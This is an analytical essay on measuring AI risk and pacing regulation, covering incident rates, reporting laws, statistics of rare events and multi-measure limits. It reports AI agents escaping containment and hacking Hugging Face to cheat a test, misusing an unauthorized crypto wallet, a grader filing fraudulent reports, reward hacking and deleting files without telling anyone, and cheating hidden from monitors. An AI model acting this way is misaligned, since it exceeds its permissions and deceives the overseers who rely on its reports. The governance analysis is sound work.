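A rate divides the number of incidents by the amount of use, such as agent runs, conversations or miles driven. Without that denominator, a rising count could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that they are reporting more of what goes wrong. If *U* is the number of uses, *p* the chance of harm per use and *r* the share of harms that someone reports, then

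count = *U* × *p* × *r*.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% |
| Count | 100 | 150 |

In this example, AI becomes twice as safe per use, but the incident count rises by 50%. Reported incidents did rise by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*, but this doesn't show whether the risk per use went up or down. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a rate of harm, because its denominator is the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use.

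AI companies have usable denominators for incident rates. AINews reports that OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and flags misbehavior within 30 minutes. The most common kinds, such as deception and getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1% of the traffic.

A company could lower its incident rate without becoming safer. If its agents cause 20 incidents in 10 million difficult runs, the rate is 2 per million. Adding 30 million trivial runs that cause no incidents, such as checking the weather, cuts it to 0.5 per million. A regulator would need separate rates for different kinds of work.

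Someone also has to decide what counts as one event. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts how OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Those posts could be counted as one incident or as 18,000.

### What companies must report

Three laws require the developers of the largest models to report serious incidents.

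| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a breach and 15 for harm, from when the developer becomes aware |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
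| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents similar to California's | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

All three leave large gaps. The Next Web points out that the German wiki case fits neither of the EU's categories cleanly, because the posts caused no security breach and no measurable harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

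None of these laws yet makes it possible to calculate an incident rate, because they require developers to report incidents but not the number of runs or hours of use that produced them. California's yearly summaries, which will start in 2027 and won't name companies, will have the same problem. A legislature could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to file usage figures with their incident reports.

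The deadlines don't ensure that a company notices an incident. OpenAI has disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June but that the company did not find or disclose them until months later. In one, a model paid for something on June 26 with cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI didn't discover this until September. A regulator who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it, even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

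### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The incidents that matter most are rare, so a company will often report none. If each run has a chance *p* of causing an incident, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company that runs the model ten million times a month could still have as many as 30,000 incidents a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs three million runs without an incident. If one incident occurs, it needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

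*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

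Estimating the rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below some limit. With *k* deaths, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* of the rate, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

AI agents build up experience faster than cars do, because a company can run many copies at once. At ten million runs a month, three months without an incident would lower the upper bound on the incident rate to one in ten million runs. At that rate, there could still be an average of one incident a month. By then the company may also have a new model with no record.

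Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether the incident rate is rising. Suppose serious incidents go from 16 one year to 25 the next while use stays the same. That is a 56% increase, but if the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A rule that limited how fast incidents could increase would therefore regularly penalize companies for bad luck.

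### When a few events do most of the damage

A plain count also treats events of very different severity as equal. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has one entry for a system that misread graduates' names at an Arizona college and one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. One fraud entry covers a victim who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, and another covers a platform linked to $75 million in criminal proceeds.

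Weighting incidents by damage can still give no warning of the worst one. Suppose 999 incidents cost $10,000 each and the thousandth costs $10 billion. The average is $10,000 until the last incident and about $10 million afterward.

Losses from disasters often follow a power law, in which the chance that an incident costs more than *x* dollars is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative exponent. If the exponent is −1.1, the worst 1% of incidents cause about two-thirds of the total damage. If it is −1, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of past losses tends to keep growing as more data come in. Nobody knows the exponent for AI incidents, and it may change as models improve.

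In a study that The Decoder describes, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that even if models cheat at the same rate as before, more capable ones could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work. A rule that held the incident rate constant would allow the damage to grow.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most influential AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. But no customer data was stolen, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

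The political response was large. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the AI Act in October, over breaches by agents.

A rule that counted incidents would have given this attack the same weight as the misread names, and a rule that added up losses would have given it almost none. Legislators and regulators reacted to what the attack suggested about later models. Amodei, who cites the attack as a reason for pacing, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An incident rate would not include this forecast because it counts only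 past events.

The databases would also be a poor place to look for the next such event. The attack came from models still in testing, and MIT's overview of reported incidents classifies only 2% as occurring before deployment.

### Cheating per run

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does have a denominator. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

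The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every developer faces the same tasks, so no developer can improve its score by adding easy ones. A regulator can also obtain the score within weeks of getting access to a model, without waiting for someone to be hurt.

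The score doesn't measure real harm. If real work resembled the tests, a company that ran Astra ten million times a month would see 80,000 cases of cheating a month, nearly all of them probably trivial, but the score doesn't show how many would be serious. Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios, and a different set could change both the rates and the ranking.

Tests of this kind can also miss cheating. The British institute, AISI, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may overlook some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its transcript analysis. A model that learned to hide its cheating could therefore look like one that had stopped cheating.

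### A limit on incidents

A rule in this unit might read: "No company may deploy a more capable model while its current models cause more than one serious incident per million agent runs." Unlike a limit on compute or benchmark scores, it would directly address the events that lead people to sue. It would help labor ministries very little, since only 5 of Atherton's 148 entries concern jobs, pricing or other economic harms.

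A rule based on incident rates would control pace only indirectly, though. A company with a clean record could improve its models as fast as it liked, while one with a bad record would have to wait even if its progress was slow. The rule would be a safety gate in Leicht's sense, so the pace would depend on how long the safety work took.

The greater danger is that companies would stop looking for incidents. OpenAI discloses incidents voluntarily, under a policy it published in September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If each disclosure counted toward a limit, OpenAI would be worse off than a rival that had investigated nothing. Companies already have some reason not to disclose incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did, though a spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

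Regulators can't safely leave the counting to AI either. The most recent case on OpenAI's page, from October 6, involves a model the company used as an automated grader. According to Forlini, the model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside the companies, which would make incidents harder to suppress because the evaluators could search the logs themselves. They would still need a legal duty to report what they find and protection from losing access for reporting it.

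### Near misses as an early warning

A supporter of this unit could reply that a regulator can count near misses instead of waiting for harm. Airlines and their regulators study near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If near misses are a thousand times as common as harms, a regulator can collect 96 of them with about a thousandth of the exposure needed to collect 96 harms, which would remove most of the statistical difficulty.

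An incident involving OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offers some support for this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack itself only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later. The warning came in time, but nobody was required to report it to a regulator.

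Near misses are a better guide to what could go wrong with AI than to how often it will. They can predict the amount of harm only if the ratio between the two stays fairly stable. Commercial jets change slowly, and airlines know how many flights they operate. By contrast, an AI agent that improvises a message board this year may be able to do much more with one next year, so a thousand near misses could mean one serious harm now and ten later.

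Aviation also shows that reporting depends on how regulators treat the people who report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a prompt report generally protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. But NASA warns users of its database that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to consider whether a regulator or some other agency should run such a system, and which reports should be compulsory.

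A government could copy this by requiring companies to report serious harm to a regulator while a separate agency collects near misses without penalizing anyone. Near misses could then prompt extra tests of a model, as a sharp fall in pretraining loss might. But if each one also brought the company closer to a legal limit, the reports would probably stop. The regulator would do better to base a limit on rates from tests it runs itself.

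## One institutional lag converted into every unit

Index points, working hours and near misses have no common scale, but every institution's delay can be measured in months. We can take one delay and calculate, in each unit, how much AI changes before the institution's response takes effect. California took about 23 months and two attempts to enact an AI safety law, and the authors who sued Anthropic waited 23 months for a final judgment. The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it. We round these lags to 24 and 40 months.

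### How much changes in one cycle

Suppose an institution needs *L* months to respond. In that time, a quantity that rises by *r* points a year will rise by *r* × *L*/12 points, and a quantity that doubles every *T* months will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*).

With a lag of 24 months:

- a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(24/7) ≈ 11,
- a doubling time of four months gives 2⁶ = 64,
- fourfold growth every year gives 4² = 16.

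With a lag of 40 months, the same rates give factors of about 52, 1,024 and 102. The lag is only two-thirds longer, but the factor in the four-month case is 16 times as large. A unit that moves in points would change by only two-thirds more points.

| Unit | Rate | Change in 24 months | Change in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fourfold a year (illustrative) | 16-fold | 102-fold |
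| Effective compute | 17.5-fold a year (illustrative) | 306-fold | About 14,000-fold |
| Task horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | Doubles every 7 months | 11-fold | 52-fold |
| Task horizon, late 2026 | Doubles every 3.6 months | 102-fold | About 2,200-fold |
| Epoch's capability index | 14 points a year | 28 points | 47 points |
| Anthropic's capability index | 29 points a year | 58 points | 97 points |
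| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.156 a year | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Years of 2024–2025 progress, on Anthropic's index | 1.9 a year | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| US businesses using AI | 8 percentage points a year | 16 points | 27 points |
| US jobs lost to AI | 370,000 a year (illustrative) | 740,000 | 1.2 million |
| Reported incidents | 50% a year | 2.3-fold | 3.9-fold |

The illustrative rates are the least reliable. The fourfold rate is the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute, which may not match the growth of its largest training runs. The rate for effective compute multiplies two separate estimates, and the rate for jobs is a forecast by executives. A waiting period has no rate, but a 24-month lag is about as long as twelve consecutive 60-day waits.

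These are extrapolations, and some of them probably can't happen. If loss fell by another 0.52, OpenAI's best model would typically give the correct token a probability of 81%, and text may be too unpredictable for that. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki names the unknown floor on loss as one difficulty with a perplexity limit.

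A senator who hears that effective compute will grow 306-fold in the two years before a law takes effect will probably want a much stricter law than one who hears that the share of businesses using AI will rise by 16 percentage points over the same period.

### From a tolerable change to a speed limit

The calculation also works backward. If an institution can tolerate growth by a factor of *F* in each cycle, the shortest permissible doubling time is

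*T* = *L*/log₂ *F*,

and if it can tolerate *P* points, the limit is 12*P*/*L* points a year.

Suppose a legislature can cope with a fourfold rise in task horizons per cycle. That is two doublings, so the minimum doubling time is 12 months for a 24-month lag and 20 months for a 40-month lag. Task horizons now quadruple in 7.2 months, so the legislature can cope with 7.2 months of progress at today's rate per cycle. AI could therefore advance at 30% of its present rate with a 24-month lag and at 18% with a 40-month lag.

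Applying those percentages to the other units gives their limits. For a quantity that grows by a multiple, the percentage goes in the exponent, so at 30%, fourfold growth becomes 4^0.3 ≈ 1.5-fold.

| Unit | Present rate | Limit for a 24-month lag | Limit for a 40-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 20 months |
| Training compute | Fourfold a year | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
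| Effective compute | 17.5-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch's capability index | 14 points a year | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Anthropic's capability index | 29 points a year | 8.7 points | 5.2 points |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.156 a year | 0.047 | 0.028 |

Every limit in this table is illustrative because it depends on the fourfold tolerance, which is itself only an example. A legislature that could cope with a sixteenfold rise would allow AI to advance twice as fast, and one that could cope only with a doubling would allow it to advance half as fast.

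### What makes a change tolerable

Only outcome variables, not task horizons, can help show whether fourfold is the right figure, because that depends on what happens to people and institutions. For example, when filings in the federal district courts rose by 18.8% in a year, the backlog grew by about 60,000 cases, which suggests that the courts already had more cases than they could handle.

For clerks, retirement gives a natural figure. In the earlier example, an occupation could shrink by 2.5% a year without layoffs, and a labor ministry might reasonably call that tolerable. The lag drops out of this calculation because clerks keep retiring while the ministry deliberates. But to write the limit in index points, the ministry has to know how much of the clerks' work AI takes over with each point:

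- If it is 0.2%, the limit is 12.5 points a year.
- If it is 0.5%, the limit is 5 points.
- If it is 1%, the limit is 2.5 points.

Nobody has measured this, and the answer surely differs between clerks and programmers. It may also change as the index climbs.

### How errors and delays build up

Converting compute into capability is the best-studied step. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has a formula for it:

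future horizon growth = (past horizon growth/past compute growth) × future compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues checked two families of open models. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in horizons. That is a good fit, but it comes from models that people built. The main formula leaves out research labor, and an appendix shows that adding it changes the result unless labor slows along with compute.

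Suppose a law limits compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, as in the table. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, horizons double every year, as the legislature intended. If AI researchers keep algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, horizons grow about 4.3-fold a year, and the legislature has to deal with an 18-fold rise over 24 months instead of a fourfold one.

Measurement also adds error. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times moved by less than 10%. A 10% error in today's doubling time would put the 102-fold rise over 24 months anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. Counting people's failed attempts at a task raises horizons by 28% to 47%, or one to two months of progress at the current pace.

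No formula with comparable evidence behind it links capability to use, or use to jobs. Even if each of the three conversions is right to within a factor of 1.5, the final figure could be off by a factor of 3.4 in either direction.

Delays add up too. If a cut in research compute takes six months to slow the models, and employers take another 18 months to change their hiring, workers feel no relief for two years, and by then the institution has gone through another full cycle.

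### Two verdicts on 2026

Suppose a law in force since the start of 2026 had forbidden OpenAI to progress at more than twice its earlier pace. If the law measured progress by pretraining loss, OpenAI would have easily broken it, since Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate a 7.1-fold acceleration and even METR's lowest estimate is about fourfold. OpenAI appears to have stayed within the limit if the law measured capability instead, because Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break in the trend.

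Measuring over a longer period reduces the conflict over 2026 but doesn't remove it. The average fall since GPT-4o, 0.057 a year, fits gw's account of delayed research. The average also suits an institution with a 24-month lag, which has to absorb the whole change however unevenly it arrives. But it is still 2.6 times the old trend, which exceeds the limit. A law that names both units therefore has to specify in advance which one prevails.

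### Letting any measure bind

One answer is to apply several limits and act when a company exceeds any of them. Pachocki's common limits and Kaplan's set of measures could both work this way.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose that each of three measures has a 10% chance per year of wrongly reporting an acceleration, a 60% chance of catching a real one, and errors unrelated to those of the others:

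| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 94% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 65% |

Real measures would do worse than this, because an index and a task horizon come from tests of the same models and are often wrong together. Pretraining loss and job losses have less in common with an index, so adding either one to it would help more than adding another benchmark.

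A law could vary the consequence with the number of measures that exceed their limits. It could send outside evaluators into the company if one measure did, and stop the next training run if two did. Under that rule, OpenAI would have faced extra tests in 2026 and continued training.

Using several measures also makes cheating harder. Larsen and colleagues observe that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so pass a perplexity limit, but its index score would reveal its capability. They consider a perplexity freeze good but weaker than other ways of pacing, and would accept it as part of a larger system.

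### Resetting a fast limit from slow results

A central bank sets an interest rate, watches inflation and corrects the rate at later meetings, so it doesn't need to know in advance which rate will produce 2% inflation. A pacing agency could treat research compute, which companies control, the same way by setting a limit and adjusting it as results come in.

The AI Futures Project proposes a version of this. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. The government would measure capabilities using something like Epoch's index and some private tests, and change the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. An auditor then wouldn't have to separate safety from capabilities work, because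 a company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

The danger is that an agency corrects again before its last correction has had time to work. Suppose a company spends 60% of its compute on research and gains 14 index points a year, while the agency wants 7, and that gains are proportional to the research share a year earlier. Every six months, the agency measures the annual pace over the last half year and multiplies the company's research share by 7 divided by that pace.

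| Months since the law took effect | Measured pace, in points a year | New research share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 30% |
| 6 | 14 | 15% |
| 12 | 14 | 7.5% |
| 18 | 7 | 7.5% |
| 24 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 30 | 1.75 | 60% |

The first cut was exactly right, but the agency couldn't see that yet and kept cutting. Then it overcorrected the other way and put the company back where it started. If it had waited 18 months after the first cut, it would have measured 7 points and left the share at 30%.

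Waiting has a downside, though, because task horizons grow 32-fold in 18 months at today's pace. Smaller corrections would help. The agency could also use two schedules. It would adjust the research share every few months based on an index, and reconsider the 7-point goal every year or two based on jobs, court cases and incidents. The index would then be an intermediate target like those central banks use.

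### Matching the instrument to the risk

Felipe Calero makes the fullest case for adjustable limits in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He bases it on "critical windows", ranges of capability in which preparation helps most because the danger is close enough to study but hasn't arrived. For unemployment, the window might open when AI starts to displace workers and voters begin to demand help. A slowdown is most useful inside a window, but nobody knows exactly where the windows are, so a government needs limits it can tighten and loosen.

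Unused algorithms and better chips also accumulate under a limit, which makes the forbidden level of capability cheaper to reach. Over time, more groups can afford to break the limit, and each has more to gain from breaking it. Calero would therefore let capability keep rising slowly, which relieves some of the pressure to break the limit.

What to limit depends on where the harm comes from. Calero would restrict research compute because dangerous new capabilities come from research. To address job losses, which come from use, Calero would tax deployment, with higher rates for more capable models.

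A cap is better than a tax when the harm could appear all at once, because a cap fixes the quantity. When the harm grows smoothly, a tax is better because it stops only the less valuable uses. But a tax weakens as AI becomes more profitable. If the price a company is willing to pay for research compute rises by 40% a year, the increase will cancel out a price-doubling tax after about two years.

Calero's full proposal for research has three layers:

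- a hard cap on each company's total research compute,
- a tax that climbs as a company approaches the cap,
- a separate cap on single training runs, in case a company puts its whole allowance into one.

A company with an approved safety case could get a higher cap, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

The tax on deployment is the weaker half, as Calero partly concedes. It assumes that more capable models replace workers while less capable ones help them. If job losses depend instead on how much people use AI, a flat tax would work better, and if AI displaces nobody, there should be no tax. Businesses could also switch to models whose weights anyone can download, which limits how high the tax can go. Someone also has to rank models by capability, so the tax has the same problems as an index.

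Calero suggests automatic circuit breakers, or a schedule of limits that takes effect unless officials override it. Either would shorten the delay between a warning and a response. But a circuit breaker tied to a noisy measure would go off by mistake, so requiring two measures would be better.

### Input limits, gates and speed limits together

Leicht would use input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. Input limits already have some support in the industry, and Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers.

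Each kind of limit works in cases where the others fail. Suppose a company may spend at most 30% of its compute on research (an input limit), must show that its models don't evade monitoring (a safety gate), and may gain at most 8 index points a year (a speed limit). If its researchers find a far better algorithm, the company could gain 20 points without exceeding its research share, and only the speed limit would stop it. If a new model gains just 3 points but has learned to hide its cheating, only the safety gate would stop it. If the company makes its models underperform on the tests, the input limit still slows its experiments.

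The order in which they become feasible also matters. Auditors could start checking compute shares before anyone agrees on an index. The AI Futures Project similarly orders its proposals from easiest to hardest, starting with a temporary pause and ending with a legal ceiling on risk. It would have governments adopt either compute shares or an age rule for models, but not both.

### What each extra measure costs

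Verifying even one measure takes a lot of work. Under the plan by Larsen and Dean, a company logs every job and publishes descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it says are unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute secretly went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time, compared with only 45% if 2% did. Someone would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research.

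A second measure needs its own version of all this. An index requires secret tests, a perplexity limit requires a text that no company has trained on, and a job trigger requires surveys that arrive on time. Companies can dispute every definition in court. The EU has already had to postpone rules because the technical standards weren't ready.

Adding measures also makes a law harder to explain. A voter can understand a rule that the length of tasks AI can complete must take at least a year to double, but not one in which an agency uses an index to reset a research share and the index's goal depends on layoffs. Central banks handle this problem by announcing one inflation target and leaving the rest to their staff, which works only while people trust the staff.

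A limit expressed as a single number can still be hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk, for example, would allow a company to run no more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Assessors would have to judge how much risk a company is running. Companies would lobby to influence those judgments, and nobody could prove that a judgment was biased.

A legislature could keep its first law short by limiting one quantity and authorizing an agency to add others. The agency could then tighten the rules without waiting for another bill. Calero raises the objection that a government with the power to slow AI might use it even when something else would work better.
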